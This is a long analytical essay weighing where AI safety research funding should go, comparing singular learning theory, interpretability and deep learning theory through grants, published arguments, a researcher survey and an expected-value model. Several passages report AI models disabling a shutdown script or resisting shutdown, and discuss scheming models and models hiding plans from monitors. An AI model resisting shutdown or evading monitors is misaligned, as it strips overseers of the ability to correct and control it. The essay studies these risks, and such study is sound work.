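Timaeus did not require deep knowledge of SLT for any of the four posts it advertised in early 2025. The research lead needed a doctorate or equivalent experience. The two research scientists needed a bachelor's degree, a strong mathematical background and a good understanding of machine learning, and the engineer needed experience building research software. Their work would include running experiments on models with hundreds to billions of parameters. So a capable physicist or programmer could start contributing to LLC experiments fairly soon, but someone without a background in geometry might need years of study to extend Watanabe's theorems.

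Resolution pays much more than Timaeus did. Timaeus offered between $70,000 and $140,000 a year for each of its four posts. Resolution's salaries for in-person engineers range from $236,000 to $930,000, according to Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer*. A staff engineer, two levels above mid-level, gets $670,000, the same amount Timaeus requested in 2024 to fund five people, their computation and their travel for eight months. Resolution is competing with AI companies for engineers who can automate research, so some of the growth in SLT's budget will go to higher salaries rather than more staff.

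Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers who could found new teams limits how much funders can spend. It plans to hire people who do not need substantial mentoring, and acknowledges that this could leave fewer opportunities for those who do. Murfet and Hoogland have mentored newcomers at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, according to its page *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*. If experienced people move to Resolution and spend less time teaching, SLT could produce more results in the next two years but have fewer independent researchers afterwards.

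Mechanistic interpretability is less exposed to this problem because it has more teams. A student who can't find a place with one group can apply to another, and can learn from more published code and worked examples. That advantage increases the program's total value but matters less for its marginal value, since one more supervisor probably makes a bigger difference in a field that has only a few.

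### AI systems that prove theorems

At its launch, Resolution cited two signs that automated alignment research may now be possible. Coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025, which made automated experiments feasible, and AI systems had begun to make progress in mathematical research. The main example of that progress was the recent refutation of a Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points in the plane.

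If this progress continues, an organization that wants to advance SLT may need fewer people who can prove difficult theorems. Geometers who can make progress on the theory's open problems have been one of SLT's scarcest resources, and several of those problems are stated precisely enough to give to an AI system. One is to find the exact λ of networks with one hidden layer in the cases where Kurumadani has only an upper bound. Another is to calculate the bounded terms of the free energy for a particular model, which would help settle whether λ log n is large enough to matter at realistic amounts of data.

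Other problems are not yet ready for a proof. Before researchers can prove that SGD prefers solutions with a low LLC, they must choose a mathematical model of SGD's noise. If the model is too simple, they could prove the theorem but would learn little from it about training. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that the best human researchers are still better than AI at judging which theorems to prove and which experiments to run.

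A proof can also be correct without giving people much understanding. For safety, developers need to know which of a theorem's assumptions hold in a real training run, and a proof checker can't establish that.

These remaining tasks limit how much faster the whole program can go. Suppose, to use invented figures, that proving theorems takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project still takes 64% as long as before, because the rest of the work is no faster. To gain more, researchers would also have to automate their experiments and the choice of what to study. Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to try using AI in its theoretical work but is unsure how much AI will help.

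Easier theorem proving does not clearly favor SLT over the other theories. Infinite-width and dynamical theories also have well-defined open problems, and their results are often easier to test on small networks. Mechanistic interpretability benefits less from theorem proving because it has no agreed definition of a feature. But it can benefit from AI agents that write code and run experiments, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already used such agents to audit models. These agents may improve a measurement that turns out not to matter, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with SAE reconstruction scores. Theorists' agents may similarly prove many results about an unrealistic model of training.

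For a mathematician choosing a career, skill at long technical proofs is probably worth less than it was in 2025. The ability to turn observations about real networks into precise, testable conjectures may be worth more, because AI can now follow up many more such conjectures.

### Budgets as evidence of merit

Funding records show what a program can attempt. Timaeus could not carry out all of its 2024 plan with 12% of the money, and Resolution can now pay for engineers and computation that Timaeus could not. The records also show which people funders trust, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a theory is true or will become useful.

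One reason is that funders often back people whose technical claims they can't evaluate. Adam Gleave, who informally advised Timaeus and supported its 2024 request, praised the team's execution but reported not understanding SLT well enough to judge its tractability. Coefficient Giving had six weeks to consider Resolution. That is enough time to assess the founders' records and the case for a portfolio, but it would be very little time to newly evaluate every theory in it.

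Funding also changes for reasons unrelated to research. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links the next large increase in safety funding to AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If those gifts reach AI safety, budgets for all four programs could rise even without good research results.

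The size of a grant also depends on what the work costs and how many people are available to do it. Stan reports that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Resolution's grant is more than four times as large, but that doesn't mean Coefficient Giving considers Resolution's research four times as promising. Resolution plans to cover several fields and to spend heavily on computation.

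Past funding decisions give another reason to be cautious about treating a small early budget as a sign of low merit. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) says that many of the funder's most important grantees did not look important at first. One of its best grants was the $250,000 it first gave in 2019 to what became MATS, then a side project by a few students. But the letter gives only the successes, and most small projects presumably stay small for good reasons.

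A grant like Resolution's should raise an estimate of SLT's chance of success only slightly. To use invented numbers, if someone gives SLT a 10% chance of full success, and thinks a large portfolio grant had a 60% chance of happening if SLT was going to succeed and a 50% chance if it was not, learning of the grant should raise their estimate to about 12%. The 60% and 50% are close because Resolution had many other attractions for a funder, including Irving's record and the plan to automate research.

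Even payment of the remaining $52 million would be little evidence about SLT, since it depends on hiring and computing needs and has no stated condition on research results. Resolution's later budget decisions would be more informative, because its research directors will see progress in learning theory, scalable oversight and the other areas up close and can move money toward the work that is succeeding. If they expand SLT work after two years of results, that will be better evidence than the original grant.

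## Published arguments and surveys on where the next researcher should go

Several researchers have published arguments about what the next person should work on. Most recommend something close to their own work, so their reasons matter more than their conclusions.

### Measurable tasks or complete understanding

In December 2025, interpretability researchers at two competing companies published nearly opposite advice within days of each other. In one of the pieces, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks was no longer its main goal. Nanda was the first author of the 2023 study that explained the modular-addition circuit, one of the most complete examples of reverse-engineering.

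It wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, to go well. It aims for its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to AGI arriving in two to five. It also believes that researchers easily fool themselves about progress, and thinks it did so when it spent much of 2024 improving SAE scores. It considers complete reverse-engineering far out of reach. Models now reason at length and use outside tools, which makes their computations harder to trace. They also self-repair, meaning that when an experimenter disables one part, other parts compensate, so the experiment gives a misleading picture of what the disabled part does.

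The team concludes from these premises that the next interpretability researcher should usually work with a proxy task. A proxy task, such as finding a hidden goal trained into a model, is an objective test on today's models that stands in for a problem researchers expect in future ones. The researcher should try the simplest methods first. The team still recommends some open-ended exploration, but suggests stopping after about two weeks to check whether the findings help with any objective task.

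The team's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much simple methods can explain. Researchers gave the model a series of math problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like resistance to human control. After reading the model's written reasoning, the team suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The explanation may not cover every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

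The team says it would still welcome a complicated method from SLT that verifiably works. But it holds research on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because the findings may not carry over to frontier models. Much of the evidence for SLT comes from these small models. By this argument, the next SLT researcher should extend practical tests like the reward-model experiment before proving more theorems.

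The best reply came from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, who argued in the comments on the team's post that nobody can plan major discoveries this way. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and a ten-year limit might have steered them toward smaller questions. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team thinks there is already too much of it because researchers enjoy it, and that the next person should therefore move toward practical work.

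That answer depends on how crowded each kind of research is, which the Google DeepMind team admits is hard to judge for complete reverse-engineering. Arb Research roughly estimates that far more people work on reverse-engineering circuits than on pragmatic interpretability, which gives the team some support. But one of the team's own examples counts against its answer. The steering experiment that exposed misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when Anthropic researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model believe it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic group, uses objective tasks to check findings at the end but doesn't find them very helpful for choosing what to explore. Google DeepMind attributes the group's success partly to good judgment and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

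Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author of the study of weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao's main premise is that the same behavior often fits several explanations. A model that behaves well on every test may be trustworthy, or it may be scheming (hiding its real aims until it can act on them). Gao compares behavioral testing to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and interpretability to using a proper debugger, which lets the programmer watch the program run and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

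Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models. Developers who only know that a safety method has worked so far may not notice when it stops working. Understanding why it works gives them a better chance of knowing whether it will keep working, or at least of getting a warning before it fails.

Gao thinks Google DeepMind's complaint about missing feedback does not apply to this research. Researchers can replace a network's internal activity with what a written explanation predicts and check whether the network still performs well. They can also scramble or remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the circuit accounts for a behavior. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and make them stricter as methods improve.

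Gao cites much smaller circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Their circuit left out the MLPs and still had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The weight-sparse circuits explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But this comparison favors the newer work, because Gao's group trained its networks to be easy to interpret. Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

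One reader replied that full understanding is probably impossible because models absorb more detail from the world than one person can hold in mind. Answering a single question with certainty is not much easier, the reader argued, because it requires ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change the answer. Aiming only for explanations that are more reliable than those from simple methods would make the goal not very different from Google DeepMind's. The reader still wanted most of this research to continue, since it might produce new tools that also work on very different systems.

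Another reader gave a better reason to keep the ambitious goal. Training models against a simple detector rewards them for hiding whatever it detects, which limits how useful the detector can become. A deeper understanding of the models might let developers correct the cause of the problem instead, and might be harder to evade. Nobody has yet shown this on a frontier model.

Much of the disagreement is about total versus marginal value. Gao argues that few things would be as valuable as full understanding, even though it may be impossible to achieve. Google DeepMind argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good working on practical tasks. Both can be right if ambitious research is worth doing but already has enough people.

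### Interpretability in a race with AI capability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on other companies, academics and independent researchers to work on interpretability in general, and recommended the field especially to neuroscientists. He argued that people should not deploy extremely capable systems without understanding how they work, and that interpretability is therefore in a race with AI capability. His goal is something like a medical scan that would reliably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power.

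Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this goal within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But in the same essay he expects that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts hold, interpretability would reach the goal three to nine years after such AI arrives. Amodei hopes that restricting chip exports to China would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability, but that is too short to close the gap.

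The amount of work left also suggests a long race. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, at most about 3% had been found. Researchers also still have to explain how the features work together.

Amodei responds to the problem of time by arguing that the race is not all-or-nothing, since each advance makes models easier to diagnose. This is plausible, and the audits of Claude models support it. But the argument favors tools that help before they are complete, which is close to Google DeepMind's position. Anthropic's nearer-term goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The published audits are mostly selected cases, so they do not show how close Anthropic is to that goal.

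A short race weakens the case for SLT more, because SLT has no deployed tool to improve. One reader of Google DeepMind's post argued that if there is too little time for the technical work, some researchers should move into policy and try to gain more time. Amodei also recommends policy measures, including rules requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

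### Whether safety needs a theory of training

Hoogland and Murfet argue for a different starting point, the training data. In a paper with Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, they observe that developers align models mainly by choosing what the models learn from, such as examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or feedback based on written principles. Several internal structures can fit the same data, and developers do not know how to predict which one will form, so developers have no sound basis for confidence that their methods will work on much more capable systems.

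Better data might not be enough, because training may still settle on a simpler solution that fits slightly less well. As evidence, the paper cites an experiment in which transformers learning linear regression in context first approached a solution with a lower estimated LLC and later moved to a more complex one. However, the simpler solution generalized, while the more complex one memorized. The experiment therefore supports the proposed mechanism but not the claim that simpler solutions tend to be dangerous.

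Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn both to "read" a model's structure, through better foundations for interpretability, and to "write" it, through patterning. They also acknowledge that most of SLT assumes the training data come from a fixed source. This is a gap in their program because developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its actions and those actions help determine what data it sees next.

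The strongest objection is that developers have made models highly capable with almost no theory, so trial and error may be enough to align them as well. The paper responds with the history of steam engines, which early builders developed by tinkering. As pressures and temperatures rose, engines killed people, and engineers needed thermodynamics to make them safe. This history shows that theory can become necessary when a technology moves beyond familiar conditions, though useful engineering can come long before it. The analogy favors early work on theory only if the first serious AI accident could be too large to learn from, which many people in AI safety believe and others doubt.

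Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply to critics who think this kind of understanding is impossible, arguing that SAEs had already found rich structure in language models. That evidence looked stronger in February 2025 than it did after simpler probes outperformed SAEs. They also concede that the level of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

Even if all their premises are true, they support any theory that connects data to what a network learns. Simon and colleagues want such a theory too, but expect most of it to come from other tools. They give five kinds of evidence that it is possible:

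- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, including deep linear networks.
- Limits such as infinite width simplify the mathematics while preserving some important behavior.
- Simple empirical laws describe quantities such as the loss of a large model.
- Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training, as μP does for width.
- Different networks often learn similar things from similar data.

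The last kind of evidence, that different networks converge on similar solutions, is the most relevant to whether a theory of one network will apply to others. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more similar to those of vision models. But these comparisons depend on how researchers measure similarity, and Simon and colleagues say the range of settings in which networks converge is unknown. The 270 bracket networks are a clear counterexample to convergence, since they learned different rules from the same data.

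Simon and colleagues propose a division of labor in which learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, interpretability is its biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality is its psychology. Interpretability researchers find phenomena for theorists to explain, such as the waves that networks use to do modular addition, and theorists may be able to define terms such as "feature" precisely. Simon and colleagues think SLT has the same goal as learning mechanics but uses different tools, and they hope the two groups will share methods.

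They reply to several objections besides the one about AI understanding itself first:

- **Decades of research have produced no theory.** Deep learning's practical success is recent, many more researchers now study it, and major sciences usually took decades to develop.
- **The systems that theorists understand are too simple.** A theory of one part can be useful before anyone can explain a whole language model. Theorists have already used the neural tangent kernel to trace a model's predictions back to its training examples.
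- **Only high-level behavior matters.** Researchers probably need to study models at every level, as they do with living things.
- **The missing theory is about data.** A complete account needs both a theory of the data and a theory of how networks learn from them.

These replies show that the project is reasonable, but not that it will be useful for safety in time. Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to value scientific understanding over performance on benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's advice to judge ideas by what they achieve on a task. Both groups recommend running simple experiments often.

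Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Quick Paper Review* that Simon and colleagues had made a stronger case that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. In Chan's view, theory had so far mainly explained results that experimenters already knew. Chan also considered learning mechanics less ambitious than interpretability, since it does not try to work out the algorithm in any particular network and so could not be used to audit one. The comparison of learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology partly answers this objection, because physics is useful to biologists without explaining any particular animal. But someone who needs to audit a model next year needs interpretability.

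One reader suggested that because today's sophisticated theory is only weakly connected to frontier models, researchers should study the data instead. Chan replied that there may be no adequate explanation to find. Chan added that data cannot be the full explanation, because a rock would learn nothing from any amount of it.

Three days after the review, Chan partly withdrew its criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had thought of μP as the achievement of one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang. After rereading the literature, Chan realized that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain about how signals travel through very wide networks with random weights. Chan had overlooked that work because it was called mean-field theory, a name also used for the theory of how features change in wide networks. Yang's Tensor Programs, a framework for calculating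 the behavior of many kinds of network at infinite width, extended both lines of work. Chan concluded that this was a real research tradition, with results that build on one another and predictions that hold in practice.

Chan used to suggest, without much conviction, that young people who like mathematics more than engineering work on SLT or study how networks compute with more features than they have neurons. Because of the change, Chan's answer became "probably the Mean Field Theory and Tensor Programs work".

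This is weak evidence against SLT, because Chan had learned something favorable about mean-field theory and gave no new reason to think less of SLT. Chan also thanked Vaintrob and Hänni, both critics of SLT, for conversations on the topic. The advice was not about safety. When a reader objected that μP only keeps signals inside a network at a stable size, Chan agreed that it is not relevant to safety by itself. μP does count against the view that deep learning theory never produces anything useful. Students who want a theory with a practical success behind it therefore have a reason to follow Chan's new advice, but those who want to reduce risks from AI would need another argument.

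### A 2025 survey of AI safety researchers

The most relevant survey is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization. O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they invited 515 researchers to rate these areas, and 53 researchers, about 10%, rated at least one.

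Respondents rated two claims on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance claim was that solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability claim was that about $10 million of additional funding over two years would produce "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25 and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each claim.

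| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Rank | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 | 3–4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 | 7–8 |
| Changing pretraining to improve interpretability | 4.00 | 3.80 | 15.20 | 27 | 5 |
| Developmental interpretability | 3.75 | 3.29 | 12.32 | 50 | 7–8 |
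| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 | 55 | 7–8 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 | 6–7 |
| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 2.67 | 3.33 | 8.89 | 68 | 3 |
| Double descent and overparameterization | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 74 | 3 |
| Implicit bias of optimization algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 75 | 3 |
| Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 76 | 3 |

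The top area is close to the empirical science of training, because it covers forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow. Testing interpretability methods also did well. The four areas of deep learning theory were near or at the bottom. (Double descent is a pattern in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to find some solutions rather than others.)

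The exact ranks mean little, because so few people rated each area. All three people who rated the importance of the top area gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 1, it would have scored 15.58 and ranked 23rd. Developmental interpretability scored slightly above feature and circuit analysis, but one or two people could have reversed that order by answering differently.

SLT's rank also depends on which survey area it is counted under. It is the main theory behind developmental interpretability, which ranked 50th. But the survey described loss landscape analysis, which ranked last, as research on the geometry of the loss, how training moves through it, and how this relates to generalization, and that description also fits SLT fairly well. Different people probably rated the two areas, since respondents chose broad categories that matched their expertise and then rated the areas within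 them.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that their questions may disadvantage long-term research. This could explain the low scores for tractability, which raters judged over a two-year period. It doesn't explain the low scores for importance, because the three raters judged that by what would happen if someone solved the area's problems, however long that took. They doubted that even a successful theory would do much to prevent severe harm.

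The survey does not allow reliable comparisons between fields, because a high score may mean only that a field's raters were generous. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each area. About a tenth replied, and they chose which categories to rate. Researchers may overrate their own fields, and because the responses were anonymous, nobody can check whether these respondents did. People who like a field may also be more willing to answer questions about it.

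The low scores for deep learning theory are somewhat more informative because they came from people who had chosen that category, and enthusiasm for their own field would have raised the scores. But people often study theory for scientific reasons, so they may have no strong views about its safety benefits. Three people are also too few to represent the field, and the same three probably scored all four areas.

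The survey is better evidence that informed people disagree. O'Brien and colleagues list feature and circuit analysis second among the areas with the most disagreement. Its importance ratings had a variance of 2.95, so they typically differed from the average by about 1.7 points on a five-point scale. Raters agreed much more closely about validating and applying interpretability methods. This suggests researchers can agree on the value of testing interpretability while disagreeing about the value of looking for more circuits. The survey closed in March 2025, before the experiments on weight-sparse transformers and patterning, so opinions may have changed since.

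### Why informed people disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they expect different amounts of time before AI systems become dangerous. In an invented example, a practical tool takes two years to develop, a theory takes ten, and both projects are otherwise equally likely to succeed. If there is an 80% chance of having two years but only a 10% chance of having ten, the theory must be worth eight times as much as the tool to have the same expected value. If the chances are 90% and 60%, it needs to be worth only 1.5 times as much. AI could also shorten the longer project by doing some of the research, which is one reason a reader of Gao's essay still thought ambitious interpretability could finish in time.

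The time left before AGI does not explain all of the disagreement. Google DeepMind says it would favor frequent tests even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks research with quick feedback makes faster progress. The groups also judge progress differently. Gao counts a smaller circuit that passes a stricter test as progress toward full understanding. Google DeepMind would ask what someone can do with the circuit. It also sees no sign that networks designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough for frontier use. Simon and colleagues would look for a correct quantitative prediction about training.

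Each standard can mislead. A theory can predict the loss accurately but give no information about dangerous behavior. A practical task can be a poor substitute for the real problem, as Google DeepMind acknowledges. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" might do well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

Ngo prefers research that would let people know in advance that a solution works. He considers mechanistic interpretability one of only two areas of AI safety that seem reliably beneficial, along with agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. Rohin Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, argued in reply that incremental methods could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can be sure beforehand that they will.

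This difference matters most if a model might learn to evade its overseers. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous plans in tests. If its misses are random, a model that has to get past it three times will succeed only once in a thousand attempts. If the model has learned to hide its plans from the monitor, it could succeed every time. People who worry about the second case have more reason to fund theory or complete explanations. But not every theory would provide the assurance they want. Learning mechanics, for example, aims to predict typical cases accurately rather than guarantee anything about the worst case.

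Researchers also differ in how much they trust idealized models. Murfet and Hänni can agree about what a theorem proves and still disagree about whether its leading terms matter in real networks. Simon and colleagues expect simple cases to reveal principles that carry over to large models, as they have in physics. Google DeepMind worries that findings from small systems will turn out to be quirks of those systems. This is one of the easier disagreements to reduce, because researchers can test an idealized model's predictions on larger networks. Better experiments can't settle how much safety assurance is worth the effort of getting it.

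Nearly all of these people have a stake in the answer. Gao helped develop sparse circuits, Hoogland and Murfet develop SLT, and Simon and colleagues work on the theories they recommend. Amodei's company, Anthropic, plans to use interpretability commercially, and he told competitors to invest more in it if they did not want Anthropic to gain an advantage. Agreement among a field's own members is therefore weak evidence of its value, though a stake doesn't make their arguments wrong, since people often choose a field because they already believe in it.

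Statements that go against someone's earlier work deserve more weight. Google DeepMind's team turned away from complete reverse-engineering, which Nanda's earlier work had helped make seem possible. Chan publicly corrected a harsh review within days. Both cases are imperfect evidence, because the team now has a stake in its new approach and Chan changed only part of the original view. These published arguments include no comparable case for SLT. A former critic who adopted SLT's methods after a successful test, or a leading supporter who gave them up after a failed one, would be more informative than another recommendation from either side.

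## An explicit expected-value calculation

Nobody has measured the terms of the expected-value formula for the four programs, so the inputs here are illustrative. They show which disagreements change where the next dollar should go.

### Diminishing returns

Some research problems are so unfamiliar that nobody knows their difficulty even to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studies how to set priorities among such problems, developed a model for them, described in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. It assumes that researchers will solve a problem once total spending reaches some amount D, and not before. Since D is unknown, the model spreads the probability evenly over the plausible orders of magnitude. D is as likely to fall between $10 million and $20 million as between $100 million and $200 million, so each doubling of total spending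 adds an equal chance of success. If the plausible range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose each doubling of a field's total spending adds 5 percentage points to its chance of success. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the chance of success by that point is about 50%. If a field has already spent z million dollars, another $1 million adds 5 × log₂((z + 1)/z) points.

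| Already spent | Chance added by the next $1 million |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 1.3 points |
| $14 million | 0.50 points |
| $32 million | 0.22 points |
| $165 million | 0.044 points |
| $500 million | 0.014 points |

The next $1 million therefore does about 90 times as much in a field with $5 million of past spending as in one with $500 million.

The rows in between show how a very large grant reduces the value of the next small one. Suppose SLT had spent $5 million before Resolution received its grant. If SLT's share of the grant is $9 million over three years, which is a low estimate, the next $1 million adds 0.50 points instead of 1.3. If the share is $27 million, it adds 0.22. If SLT somehow received all $160 million, the next $1 million would add 0.044 points, a thirtieth of the original figure. In that last case the grant itself would add about 25 points, so it could be an excellent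 use of money even though a further small donation would add little.

This assumes that other funders don't react, which Cotton-Barratt calls unresponsive funding. In practice, a large grant might attract more donors, or the large funder might give a dollar less for every dollar that others provide. In that last case, a small donor to SLT is in effect paying for whatever the large funder supports instead.

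Cotton-Barratt also argues that a whole field has roughly logarithmic returns if it contains many problems of widely varying difficulty, the harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Mechanistic interpretability meets these conditions fairly well because it can produce many separate tools. SLT meets them less well because its full success depends heavily on one problem, the relation between the Bayesian posterior and SGD. For a single problem, the smooth curve describes only our uncertainty about how much work the problem needs, and researchers could spend years without success and then solve it suddenly.

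The approximation is also poor near the beginning of a field, which is where it favors SLT most. If a useful SLT result also required $50 million of routine engineering on large models, raising total spending from $5 million to $6 million would not by itself raise the chance of success. A $100 million grant would then make a small one more valuable, because the next $1 million would add 0.13 points. Returns can instead fall faster than the model predicts. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a case in which lines of inquiry differ enormously in promise and researchers can tell which are best, so total progress approaches a ceiling.

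Difficulty enters the model only through a logarithm, so saying that SLT is difficult is not enough to cancel a 90-fold advantage. Changing the estimate from an even chance of success within a thousandfold increase in spending to a two-thirds chance within a hundredfold increase only about doubles the value of the next dollar. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that a claim of a 100-fold difference in tractability needs a special reason, such as the lack of any feasible plan. Vaintrob and Hänni's objections to SLT's leading terms are of this kind. If they are right, the next dollar could add almost nothing to the chance of full success, however little funders have spent so far.

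### The time left for results to matter

Let h be the yearly rate at which the window for useful work closes, for example because a developer trains a system whose failure would be irreversible. If h is constant, a result due in T years arrives in time with probability

e^(−hT)

At h = 0.35, the window has a 30% chance of closing within the first year. A result due in 3 years has a 35% chance of arriving in time, and one due in 8 years has a 6% chance, so the earlier result is about 5.8 times as likely to be useful. At h = 0.1, the chances are 74% and 45%, and the ratio is about 1.6.

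The main recent evidence for a high h is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

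The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines in response. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, unless developers deliberately slow down. If the window closes when such AI arrives, h is roughly 0.4 to 0.9 until 2028. If h stayed the same after that, a result due in 3 years would be about 7 to 100 times as likely to arrive in time as one due in 8.

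These forecasts can change quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Three months later, they inferred from METR's report an amount of acceleration that had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model.

Other informed people expect much slower change. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median date, if that happens, was 2050. Together these imply a 40% chance by 2050 and an h of about 0.02. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The experts also answered before METR's report. They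 expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May, which suggests the experts' near-term forecasts were too slow.

A donor who is unsure which view is right should average the chances of arriving in time, not the values of h. With even odds on h = 0.35 and h = 0.02, a 3-year result has a 65% chance of arriving in time and an 8-year result has a 46% chance, a ratio of 1.4. Averaging the values of h first would give a ratio of 2.5. The slower scenario therefore has more influence on the choice than its probability suggests. One reason to discount that scenario is that other people would have more time to do the same research, so a dollar spent now might only bring the result forward.

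The constant rate is another simplification. The comparison between 3-year and 8-year projects depends on the risk between years 3 and 8. If h is 0.6 in the first year and 0.1 afterward, the ratio is still 1.6, because the higher first-year risk reduces both projects' chances by the same factor. Very short timelines mainly favor work that is useful within months, which neither of these projects is.

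Automated research could shorten the 8 years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must make researchers' labor perhaps ten times as fast to double overall progress, because researchers also need computation for experiments and new ideas become harder to find. In Cotra's simple model, where labor and experiments matter equally, the rate at which researchers discover improvements rises with the square root of the speed of their labor. If SLT followed the same rule, a tenfold gain in labor would make SLT research about 3.2 times as fast and reduce the 8 years to 2.5. At h = 0.35, the chance of arriving in time would rise from 6% to 41%.

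A strict bottleneck would allow less improvement. In a case that Thomas Kwa considers, tasks other than coding take half of researchers' time, so even instant coding would at most double their output. Work that would have taken eight years would then take four, and at h = 0.35 it would have a 25% chance of arriving in time.

But AI also speeds up AI development, which shortens the time available. If it makes both kinds of research s times as fast, h becomes sh and T becomes T/s, so their product and the chance of arriving in time stay the same. A safety program therefore benefits only if AI speeds up the program more than it speeds up AI development. AI may speed up SLT's proofs that much, but it may not do the same for the choice of realistic assumptions, and AI companies can use unreleased models that a nonprofit may lack.

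### The value of succeeding together

Let SLT have a 0.1 chance of success and mechanistic interpretability a 0.3 chance, and assume for now that their chances are independent and both arrive in time. SLT's success alone is worth 1 unit, interpretability's is worth 3, and if both succeed they add another 10. One reason for such a bonus would be that SLT could identify training data that favors a good solution, and interpretability could check whether the network had learned it. With p for SLT's chance and q for interpretability's, the total expected value is

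p + 3q + 10pq

or 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.3.

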